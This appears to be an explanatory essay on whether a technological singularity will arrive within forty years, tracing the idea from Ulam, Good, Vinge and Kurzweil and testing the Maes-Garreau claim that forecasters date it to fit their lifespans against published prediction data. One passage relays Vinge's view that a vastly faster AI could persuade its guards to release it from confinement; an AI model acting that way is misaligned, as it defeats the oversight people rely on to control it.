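# Will the singularity arrive within forty years? The evidence on the date and on forecasters' personal stakes

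## What the singularity is and where the forty-year figure comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technological progress speeds itself up, usually through machines that improve their own intelligence, until it moves too fast for people to foresee or control. The best-known forecast puts it in 2045, forty years after the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Critics suspect that forecasters choose dates like this one because they hope to live to see the singularity. Forecasters did not all expect the same thing to happen, so a reader needs to know what each expected before judging the date or the suspicion.

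### The history of the idea

Kurzweil traces the word to mathematics. As x shrinks towards zero, 1/x grows past every finite limit, and mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. Astrophysicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where matter in theory becomes infinitely dense.

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) described his late friend, who had worked on the theory of computing in his last years. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no date for the event and did not mention thinking machines. He also left it unclear which of them had used the word, though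 later authors, including Kurzweil, attribute the sentence to von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Vinge and Kurzweil both date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than itself. Those could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence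 far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes the same passage in his book but stops just before this condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but that deadline has passed.

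Vinge did the most to spread the term, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He kept Good's runaway process but added ways it could begin. Superhuman intelligence might come from a single computer, from a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Once it existed, he argued, people could no more predict what came next than animals can predict what humans will do.

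Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for the previous thirty years. Vinge avoided what he called "a relative-time ambiguity" by giving calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil's definition is broader than either. He describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change will be so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". It includes self-improving machines, but also tiny medical robots in the bloodstream and a gradual merger of human and machine thought. He arrived at 2045 by extending long-run trends in computing. Vinge expected every model of the future to fail at the singularity, but Kurzweil finds it difficult, "although not impossible",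 to look beyond it, and he spends much of his book doing so.

### Three things the word can mean

People who talk about the singularity today usually mean one of three events. The oldest is Good's intelligence explosion. The second is economic growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. The third is the merger of people with their machines, which would end ageing.

The economic version is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which ordinary growth never produces. An economy that doubles every twenty years gets very large, but its size is finite at any date. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes twenty years, the next ten, then five, and the total never exceeds forty years however many doublings you add. On paper, the economy becomes infinite forty years from the start, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real economy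 can do this, so anyone who uses such a curve has to say where reality will depart from it. Kurzweil makes a weaker claim. He writes twice in his opening chapter that growth rates will remain finite, and will only look vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

These distinctions matter partly because the three events need not arrive together. Suppose that a company's AI systems spend a year designing their own successors, each round quicker than the last, until they outthink any human being at everything, and that the company then keeps them sealed inside one data centre. This would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but the economy would still grow at its usual few per cent a year and people would still age. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such systems confined, since a mind running a million times faster than its guards would have years of its own time to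 persuade them to let it out. He may be right, but the example only has to be coherent to show that a date for one event is not a date for the others.

Conversely, medicine might defeat ageing without an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil himself allows that biotechnology may do this before his medical robots are ready.

Personal survival is an expected result only of the merger. Kurzweil writes, "We will be able to live as long as we want", which he distinguishes from living forever. Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, and thought it might not even be the most frightening one. He did think immortality achievable if everything went as well as it could, but the prospect made him uneasy. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that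 kept growing might end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. So when critics explain a forecast by the forecaster's wish to escape death, it matters which event he was forecasting.

In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and several other technology executives announced that the singularity had already begun. It had not begun by Kurzweil's standard, because people had not merged with machines. Whether it had begun by Good's standard depends on how much AI systems contribute to the design of their successors, which researchers can at least try to measure.

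### Why human-level AI needs a date of its own

Much of the evidence on timing concerns human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Human-level AI is at most a precondition for a singularity, and forecasters disagree about how long a singularity would take to follow.

Vinge wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human being, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one soon afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly reserved "technological singularity" for the chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

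Kurzweil puts sixteen years between computers passing the Turing test and the singularity. In his 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s. A judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so passing is a somewhat different standard from doing nearly all intellectual work. According to a summary of the book by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of advanced AI, Kurzweil did not place the singularity in the early 2030s because machines would not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. He placed it in the 2040s, when he expected the computing capacity that people add each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

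Kurzweil chose that threshold himself, and he has not always described it in the same way. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he described 2045 as the time when the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilisation will have multiplied a billionfold. According to the publisher's blurb for his more recent book, people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and increase their intelligence a millionfold. The two figures measure different things, so they need not conflict, but the date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Kurzweil assumes that machine intelligence at least doubles every year, and at one doubling a year it takes about ten years to grow a thousandfold. Even if all his trends held, a threshold a thousand times higher or lower would move the singularity by about a decade.

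People sometimes confuse human-level AI with an earlier milestone, hardware as powerful as a brain, which is two steps before the singularity. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop at which most participants put this hardware ten to forty years away. He warned that the software would probably take longer, with many false starts.

### The two forty-year windows

The deadline implied by "within forty years" depends on when the count begins. Forty years from Kurzweil's 2005 book is 2045, while forty years from 2026 is 2066. A singularity in 2055 would therefore come ten years too late for Kurzweil's forecast but would confirm a forty-year forecast counted from 2026.

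Kurzweil has not changed his dates. The Romanian news agency Mediafax notes that he kept both 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel he published in June 2024. The Hungarian site ma.hu reported in September 2026 that he still stood by his forecast (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). The most recent account is a Popular Mechanics article by the journalist Darren Orf, which a Croatian newspaper reprinted on 7 November 2026 as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years", which means by 2045). Orf also gives 2029 for artificial general intelligence, his term for human-level AI, and traces that date back to 1999.

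The headline shows how a fixed date can look like a moving one. Forty years, thirty years and nineteen years are all the same forecast, counted from different years. Some years before that headline, the news site Futurism announced that Kurzweil had "made yet another prediction", a singularity within the next thirty years, and then quoted him repeating 2045.

Other forecasts do keep moving later. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, implying that it always will be. This criticism fairly applies to anyone who renews a relative forecast every few years, since they can never turn out to be wrong. It does not apply to Kurzweil, who named a year and has not changed it.

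### How to read a forecast

A year on its own tells you rather little. Forecasters can mean several things by it, and newspapers seldom mention which.

The year given in a forecast is often a median. One person's median is the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The other 50% covers later years and the possibility that it never happens, so the median is not the year in which she expects the event. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people reply 2030, 2035, 2050, 2100 and never, the median is 2050, which doesn't show how widely they disagree.

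A forecaster can also fix the year and give the probability. Good did this when he called an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, which put his median date before the end of 2000. Such forecasts are easy to misjudge afterwards, because one miss at slightly better than even odds is only weak evidence against a forecaster, whereas a long run of misses at 90% would be strong evidence.

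Conditional forecasts cause the most trouble because people tend to drop the condition when they repeat them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that human-level AI will ever exist and, if it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2045. Her probability of arrival by 2045 is half of 60%, or 30%. Anyone who reports her median as 2045 without the condition makes her sound much more confident than she is.

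Vinge did not say how surprised he would be by a date outside his range of 2005 to 2030. He also granted in the paper that the singularity might never come. A minority at the 1992 workshop had suggested that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. If so, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off before a singularity could occur. His range is therefore best read as a forecast of when the singularity would arrive if it is possible.

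Kurzweil's 2045 date usually comes without a probability or a range. That makes it easy to remember and to check once the year is over, but it leaves unclear whether a singularity in 2050 would count against him or nearly prove him right.

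## The argument that forecasters date the singularity to fit their own lifespans

Kurzweil was 57 when he published his forecast of a singularity in 2045, the year he would be 97. If he lives that long and the singularity brings what he expects, he would never have to die of old age. Critics have remarked since the early 1990s that people who forecast such an escape tend to date it just within their own lifetimes. Some conclude that there is no need to take the dates seriously.

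### How the charge arose

The charge goes back to "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", a talk that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. That year's festival included symposia on artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and immortality (Ars Electronica, *Genetic Art*, 1993). Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers, now usually called uploading. As the technology writer Kevin Kelly explains in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), they expected somebody to build a superhuman AI that would invent the method almost at once, so they only had to stay alive until then.

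Maes's evidence is known from an account by Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who attended the conference and had worked with her when she was a postdoctoral researcher. In a passage from his book, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), Brooks recalls that she listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading. She plotted the date each person predicted and the year that person would turn seventy. The two years matched for all of them, "just in the nick of time", as Brooks puts it.

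Nobody can check this now. Kelly reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The festival catalogue, which Ars Electronica (1993) keeps online, lists a piece under her name with a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures". Brooks does not mention how many people she plotted or how close a date had to be to count as a match. A match in every case would be remarkable, but the claim rests only on Brooks's recollection, published nine years after the talk.

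Maes also noticed that all the colleagues who were counting on uploading were men. She hypothesized that pregnancy and birth give women a more physical way of making a copy of themselves, so they might feel less need for a silicon one. Her observation is weak evidence for this if most of her colleagues were men anyway.

By Kelly's account, the journalist Joel Garreau extended the idea to any technology, arguing that once it begins to look achievable, people tend to expect it in the near future, within their own lifespan. Garreau's own book about people who hope to remake human nature, *Radical Evolution* (2005), is an example. In the excerpt on BookBrowse, he promises readers that they will see much more of the change he describes "certainly within your prospective lifetime".

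Kelly turned these hunches into a rule and named it after Maes and Garreau. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He set it one year before the end of that person's life expectancy, counted from birth. The Maes-Garreau law reads, "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

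Kelly's law is weaker than the pattern Brooks remembered. Any prediction that falls within the predictor's lifetime satisfies it, whereas Maes's colleagues had supposedly all chosen dates near the end of their lives. Kelly admitted that he had not tested the law on other technologies, and his own small tally of singularity dates was much less tidy than Maes's plot.

The charge reached a large technical audience in 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a special issue to the singularity. Its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, criticizes careless extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but objects "most of all" to people who predict fabulous advances in a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". It argues that someone obsessed with his own mortality has no use for a conscious computer 400 years from now and wants one within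 25 years at most.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, put the same thought in religious terms. He told the journalist David Kushner that the singularity was a new religion and that "fanatics always think that the end of time comes in their own lifetime". Kushner writes in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Kurzweil shrugs off such criticism.

### Kurzweil's plans for staying alive

Critics who make this argument usually have Kurzweil in mind. His father died of heart disease in 1970, aged 58, when Kurzweil was 22. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan quotes a New York Times report that Kurzweil "intends to live for hundreds of years" and to resurrect the dead, including his father.

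Ray Kurzweil has a plan for living to see the singularity. With the physician Terry Grossman he wrote *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) and *Transcend* (2009). They also founded a company that sells health supplements. The New York Review of Books describes *Transcend* as mostly detailed advice on diet, exercise and preventive medicine, and quotes its promise that readers who keep up with advancing knowledge can "live long enough to live forever".

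The plan depends on what its supporters call longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy per year. Suppose a man of eighty can expect to live another eight years. If medicine stands still, a year later he can expect roughly seven more. If medical progress during that year adds six months, he can expect seven and a half, so his remaining life expectancy still shrinks, but more slowly. If it adds fifteen months, he can expect eight and a quarter, and his remaining life expectancy keeps growing while progress continues at that pace. He therefore doesn't need a cure for ageing to exist when he is eighty, as long as each year's improvements keep him alive until the next year's.

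In 2024 Kurzweil said that he expected people to reach this point in the early 2030s, when he would be in his eighties.

### The argument in four steps

Critics seldom write the argument out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. The forecaster wants to survive.
2. The date he gives would allow him to.
3. He gives that date because he wants to survive.
4. His date is therefore no evidence of when the singularity will come.

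Kurzweil has published books on how to survive, so his wish to do so is easy to establish, but the same wish is harder to establish for forecasters in general. The editorial in IEEE Spectrum acknowledges that some versions of the singularity don't involve everlasting life, and Vinge thought an intelligence explosion might kill everyone.

The wish to survive should also affect a forecast only when the predicted event would save the forecaster. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading or a singularity might fairly directly save a person from death, while human-level AI does not appear to. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 need not expect to live any longer because of it. But if they think, as Maes's colleagues did, that uploading would follow almost immediately, the wish to survive could affect both dates.

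A forecaster may also want an early date for other people's sake. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil expects the singularity to end poverty, disease and want. A person moved by that prospect would want it as soon as possible, since each year of delay would mean more deaths. He would have no special reason to predict it for the last decade of his own life.

People can also want something without believing in it. Kelly ends his essay by admitting that he too hopes to live until the singularity and then forever, yet he distrusts the dates given by the people he writes about.

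### Whether 2045 falls within Kurzweil's lifespan

The result of the second step depends on how long the critic assumes Kurzweil will live. He turned seventy in 2018, so by the measure Brooks attributes to Maes, his date of 2045 is 27 years too late. Kelly's formula with a life expectancy of 80 gives 2027 as the last convenient year, which is also before 2045. When Kelly tallied other people's forecasts, however, he assumed they would live to 100. On that assumption, Kurzweil's last convenient year is 2047, two years after his predicted date.

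In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045, when he would be 97. Few men born in 1948, as he was, will live that long. If he had simply picked a date to suit himself, he could have picked a much earlier one that he was more likely to live to see.

A critic can reply that Kurzweil expects medicine to keep him alive until 2045, so the date does suit him. That is true, but 2060 or 2100 would suit him too, because he could wait once he had reached longevity escape velocity. He has given dates that late for other things. *The Transhuman Singularity*, an essay whose writer had recently published a guide to living forever for baby boomers, cites his prediction that "life expectancy" will stop being a meaningful term for intelligent beings between 2072 and 2099, when he would be at least 123.

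The 2045 date is inconvenient for Kurzweil if he ages like other people, and no more convenient than any later date if he does not. He needs longevity escape velocity to come early, so critics who suspect him of wishful thinking would do better to examine that forecast than his forecast for the singularity.

Young forecasters pose a similar difficulty. A woman of thirty who predicts uploading within forty years has named a date within her lifetime, but so would almost anyone her age who made a forecast of ordinary length, so we can't infer her motives from it. The wish to survive would be easier to detect in a group of mixed ages. If everyone picks the year they turn seventy, thirty-year-olds should predict uploading in forty years and sixty-year-olds in ten. Brooks remembered this pattern from the talk, and anyone with a list of dated predictions and the forecasters' birth years can look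 for it.

### Other reasons why the dates might be near

A forecaster's wish to survive might not be the reason he chose a date that would let him. To show that it was, a critic would have to show that he would have chosen a different year if he had the same information but did not fear death. Nobody has shown this for Kurzweil, and several other things could lead forecasters to choose near dates.

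Kelly proposed one of them himself. He argued that technology changes so quickly that people can no longer picture life after their own deaths. To forecast something they have to picture it, so they place it in the part of the future they can imagine, which ends around the time they die.

A failure of imagination should affect every kind of forecast, including forecasts of disaster, so we can partly separate it from the wish to survive. In his book, as *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* summarises it, Garreau thought that the singularity could well come soon, and he considered a hellish scenario as well as a heavenly one. A wish to survive cannot explain why anyone would expect a disastrous singularity soon.

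Kelly also lists several developments that people expected in about 2040, the year by which he reckoned most baby boomers would be dead. China's economy would overtake America's, the world's population would peak, and an ordinary desktop computer would match a human brain. A wish to escape death would not explain the forecast about China's economy. The coincidence with the boomers' deaths is less impressive than Kelly makes it look, because he has them born in about 1950 and living about 80 years, which puts their deaths nearer to 2030.

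Kelly's explanation is more charitable to forecasters than the accusation of wishful thinking, but it does not make their dates more reliable. If a forecaster says 2045 because he cannot imagine 2070, the date still depends on his own lifespan and tells us nothing about the technology.

Selection may also have skewed Maes's sample toward early dates. Maes collected predictions from people who had discussed uploading in public, and people who expect it soon have more reason to talk about it, or to write books about staying healthy until it arrives, than people who expect it in 2300.

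Selective publication can make forecasters appear to fit their dates to their own lifespans even when wishful thinking plays no part. Suppose a large group of thirty-year-olds and another of sixty-year-olds estimate the date of uploading honestly, and in both groups the estimates are spread evenly over the next hundred years. If people publish only when their date falls before their eightieth birthday, the thirty-year-olds' published dates will run from now to fifty years ahead, with an average of 25, and the sixty-year-olds' will run to twenty years ahead, with an average of ten. In the published predictions, every forecaster will expect to live long enough to be uploaded, and older forecasters will on average expect uploading sooner.

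In the example, the dates are spread evenly over the years each person has left, so selection would not push them towards the end of people's lives. If the dates from Maes's forecasters really did cluster around their seventieth birthdays, this kind of selection cannot be the whole explanation.

With selection, each published date may be honest and as credible as the reasoning behind it, but the average of the published dates will be too early because the people who expected a late date never published.

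A forecast may also lead a forecaster to try to live longer. Someone who becomes convinced that ageing will be curable in thirty years has an excellent reason to start looking after himself. We would therefore expect to see Kurzweil's diet and supplements whether his wish to live produced his forecast or his forecast led him to adopt them.

Kurzweil's upbringing may also help explain his early dates. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he recalls reading the Tom Swift Jr. adventure novels between the ages of eight and ten. In each one, the young inventor goes down to his basement and comes back with an idea that saves the day. Kurzweil took from them the belief that ideas can overcome any problem, which he says was also his family's philosophy. By his account, he was an optimist about invention more than a decade before his father died. Such optimism might well lead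 him to give early dates for everything, whether or not his life depended on it. Readers should allow for that bias too, but it would come from optimism rather than a fear of death.

### When a motive is a reason to ignore a date

Even if a critic overcame these objections and showed that Kurzweil chose 2045 because he wants to live, it would not follow that the singularity will fail to arrive in 2045. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from.

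The motive can make a forecaster's prediction worthless as evidence. Suppose you give a singularity by 2045 a 10% chance, and then a forecaster says he expects one that year. If he would have named 2045 whatever the state of the technology, your estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall to 5%, because he would have said the same thing if the singularity really were coming. The editorial in IEEE Spectrum goes further and presents the convenience of the dates as the chief sign that the predictions are wrong.

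A forecast that is only partly biased still contains some information. If you knew that a forecaster's hopes always made his dates ten years too early, you could correct them by adding ten years.

Motives are also easy to find among skeptics. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) argues that people who deny that a machine could be conscious are often defending their own sense of being special. He thinks this of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a man could follow written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and that a computer is in the same position. But Brooks also explains why he thinks Searle is wrong. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, so one component's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole system lacks it. In the same chapter, he says that ridicule is no substitute for a valid argument.

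Without reasons of that kind, arguments about motives can quickly reach a stalemate, with one side accused of fearing death and the other of fearing demotion. Horgan shows how freely people can assign motives. He found Kurzweil "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008, but later wondered whether Kurzweil was now repeating the prediction only to sell books and supplements. That suspicion does not fit well with the idea that Kurzweil makes the forecast for comfort, since he could hardly take comfort in it if he no longer believed it.

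Some objections to Kurzweil's date of 2045 don't depend on his motives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded to him online in *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he objected to putting a date on it because it required fundamental conceptual advances. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500.

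Horgan's main objection in Scientific American can also be judged without knowing anything about Kurzweil's father. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, which had delayed medical applications.

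How much the motive matters therefore depends on what other evidence the reader has. Kurzweil published the computing trends from which he derived 2045, so anyone can check the data, change an assumption and recalculate the date. His hopes could not have changed the historical data, but they could have influenced the choices the data leave open, such as which trend to extend and how much machine intelligence to require before calling the result a singularity. His billionfold threshold deserves scrutiny for that reason, though a man thinking only of his own survival would have chosen a lower one. A threshold a thousand times lower would have made the date about a decade earlier, when he would be 87.

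Many people who repeat Kurzweil's date of 2045 have never looked at the trends. They trust him because of his reputation, which Bill Gates strengthened by calling him "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence", as Kushner reports. Because they are relying on his judgement, it matters a great deal that he badly wants the prediction to come true.

Readers have to trust Kurzweil even more on his forecast for longevity escape velocity, the one on which his own life most depends. *Fantastic Voyage* cites the scientific and medical literature around a thousand times, by The New York Review of Books' count. Studies of existing treatments can support advice on what to eat, but they can't measure the effect of treatments that nobody has invented, so readers have to take much of the timetable on his word.

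## Recorded predictions compared with forecasters' ages

If people date the singularity to suit their own lifespans, older forecasters should expect it sooner than younger ones. Maes reportedly found this pattern in every forecaster she looked at, but she did not keep her data. Researchers later compared published predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' ages and found almost no connection.

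### What the law predicts

In its strong form, the Maes-Garreau law says that people expect a favourable technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. If a forecaster is *a* years old and expects to live to the age of *L*, she should predict the technology in *T* years, where

T = L − a

If forecasters place the singularity at the end of their own lives and expect to live to 80, a thirty-year-old should predict it in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten. Each extra year of age shortens the forecast by a year, so a graph of years until the predicted date against the forecaster's age should show a line with a slope of −1. If age makes no difference, the line should be flat, because thirty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds forecasting in the same year will on average predict the same date.

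Real forecasts could fall in between. Forecasters who gave equal weight to the evidence and to their own remaining years would produce a slope of −½. The selective publication described earlier would produce the same slope, since the average published forecast dropped by fifteen years between the ages of thirty and sixty. A downward slope would therefore not prove that anyone's hopes had affected their judgement, but a flat slope would count against both explanations.

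The weak form of the law requires only that T be smaller than L − a, which is easy to satisfy when the forecaster is young. Suppose that 80% of unbiased forecasts fall within the next 55 years and 10% within the next ten. An unbiased 25-year-old who expects to live to 80 then has an 80% chance of naming a date within his lifetime. A wishful forecaster of the same age who was certain to name such a date would be only 1.25 times as likely to do so as the unbiased one. For 70-year-olds who expect to live to 80, the wishful forecaster would be ten times as likely. We can therefore learn little from a count of forecasts that fall within a lifetime unless we also know how old the forecasters were.

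### Counting forecasts that fall near death

Kelly tried to replace Maes's lost plot. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the singularity predictions he could find and charted them against the predictors' birthdates. *The Maes-Garreau Point* reports that half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

Kelly thought that this supported Maes and Garreau, but he worded his own law as "most", and only half of the predictions in his tally fit it. The tally also assumed that each forecaster would live about twenty years longer than the eighty or so he gives baby boomers in the same essay, which left more time for the singularity to arrive within their lifetimes.

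Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a larger test in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 published statements about the future of AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Few of the forecasters had stated a median, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer if the prediction came from a survey. He did not adjust the dates of people who had predicted only a more limited AI or a superintelligent one.

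Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year, so a forecast that fitted the strong form of the law perfectly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) scored within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false in their data.

In an earlier, simpler count, Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80. He found that 31 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 outside it. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count using only each person's earliest. This left 46 predictions, 19 within the forecaster's lifetime and 27 outside it.

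He also published the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death for 37 people, using one prediction from each. The predictions range from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it. Sixteen fall before that year, two fall in it and nineteen fall after it. Six of the 37 (16%) are within five years of expected death, the same percentage that Armstrong reported in the 2012 blog post *AI timeline predictions*.

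Sotala's totals do not quite match. He counts the same predictions as 65 in one place and 66 in another, and his list has 37 entries when it should have 46. The nine missing entries may be forecasts by people of unknown age. He counted some of those as outside the forecaster's lifetime because the dates were so distant, but he could not have turned them into a number of years. The published paper's 55 predictions match none of his totals, though restoring some repeated predictions would explain the difference.

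The assumed lifespan makes a bigger difference than the missing entries. Maes used a lifespan of seventy years, Sotala eighty and Kelly a hundred. Sotala's list can be adjusted to each of these lifespans, if we ignore small corrections for forecasters who were already old when they made their predictions.

| Assumed lifespan | Dates before death (of 37) | Dates within five years of death, before or after |
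|---|---|---|
| 70, as Maes assumed | 9 | 8 |
| 80, as Sotala assumed | 16 | 6 |
| 100, as Kelly assumed | 26 | 3 |

The forecasts support the weak form if we assume people live to 100 and contradict it if we assume they live to 80. They fit the strong form poorly in every row, since fewer than a quarter of the predicted dates fall near the forecaster's assumed death.

### How many would fall near death by chance

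Six of the 37 forecasts fell near the forecaster's expected death, but some would have done so even if nobody had thought about dying. A sixty-year-old who predicts the singularity in twenty years counts as an exact hit, whatever his reasons. To judge whether six is many or few, we need to know how many hits chance would produce.

Of Sotala's 37 dates, six fall in the eleven years centred on the forecaster's expected death, seven in the eleven years before that period, and four in the eleven years after it. In this rough comparison, the middle period doesn't stand out, although it should if forecasters had been choosing dates near their own deaths.

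Of the 37 predicted dates, 13 fall between sixteen years before the forecaster's death and five years after it. People in their late forties who predict AI in 25 years would produce the same cluster without considering when they will die, so the cluster doesn't by itself show that forecasters choose dates with their own deaths in mind.

To test whether forecasters' ages are connected to the dates they predict, we reassign the forecasts at random among the forecasters, so that a forty-year-old might receive the date that a seventy-year-old gave. We then count how many of the reassigned dates fall within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of counts we would expect if ages and dates were unrelated. If the count from the original forecasts is higher than almost all of the shuffled counts, ages and dates are probably connected.

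Suppose three forecasters aged thirty, fifty and seventy all expect to live to eighty, and predict uploading in fifty, thirty and ten years respectively. Each prediction matches the forecaster's remaining life expectancy, so all three count as hits. The same three predictions could be assigned to the three people in six ways. One gives three hits, three give one hit and two give none, for an average of one. Random assignment would therefore produce three hits one time in six, so this result is weak evidence that the predictions are related to age.

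With ten forecasters of well-spaced ages, only one deal in 3,628,800 would give everyone a hit. So even a ten-person plot that looked the way Brooks remembered Maes's would have been very strong evidence that ages and dates were connected.

The method also accounts for young forecasters. If everyone in the sample is thirty, every shuffle gives the same count as the real data, so the test correctly gives no evidence either way.

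Sotala judged by eye that the differences in his list were fairly evenly spread. The list isn't enough for a shuffle, because it gives only those differences and not the ages and forecasts that produced them. Anyone who wanted to run one could start from the predictions themselves, which Armstrong put online in *AI timeline prediction data*. He encouraged readers to work out their own median dates, preferably from a copy that left out his own.

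He also noticed that younger forecasters were more likely to expect AI within their own lifetimes, which helps to separate the two hypotheses. This is the expected pattern if age has no effect on the forecast, because people of all ages would give similar dates and the young have more years left. Under the strong form, the young would give later dates, near the end of their longer lives, and would be no more likely than older forecasters to expect AI before they die.

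Armstrong saw a possible exception in fifty-year-olds, who seemed slightly more likely than others to expect AI near the end of their lifetimes, though he called this a very weak effect. Any forecast of 25 to 30 years would fit this pattern if it came from a fifty-year-old with a lifespan of 80.

### The correlation between age and forecast

One can test the law without assuming a lifespan by checking whether older forecasters give nearer dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the same list. The group removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that did not seem to concern general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that the original compilers had missed, and the total fell from 95 to 65.

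In this version, the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI was −0.017. A correlation of −1 would mean that the forecasts fell exactly on a downward line, as the strong form requires, and zero would mean no linear relation. Older forecasters expected AI sooner, but the difference was negligible.

A sample this small cannot rule out a modest effect. If AI Impacts knew the ages behind all 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.26 to +0.23. If forecasters did aim their predicted dates at their own deaths, but missed by random amounts spread three times as widely as their ages, the correlation would be about −0.32. That is just outside the interval, so the result excludes an effect that strong.

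AI Impacts allows that some other influence might be masking the law. There are at least two candidates, one of which is a handful of very distant forecasts. Armstrong's original list includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by in 2012. A few dates that distant can dominate a correlation calculated in years. Ranking the forecasts from soonest to latest and correlating the ranks would reduce the problem.

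The period in which people made their predictions could also hide an effect of age. AI Impacts found that the six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. If those six forecasters were younger than the later ones, their near dates would partly offset any tendency among older people to expect AI soon.

The dataset does show signs of the selection effect discussed earlier. Most of its predictions come from people who chose to speak publicly. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar groups, the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later, though the gap varied widely and in one case the survey date was earlier.

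### The rule of fifteen to twenty-five years

Armstrong and Sotala did find a pattern in how far ahead people looked. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" gives the same answer at age 30 as at age 70, so this pattern would produce the flat line that AI Impacts found.

They tested it as a rival to the Maes-Garreau law, together with an explanation based on careers. A researcher who predicts AI in about twenty years can claim that his work will matter soon, but nobody can prove him wrong while he is still working.

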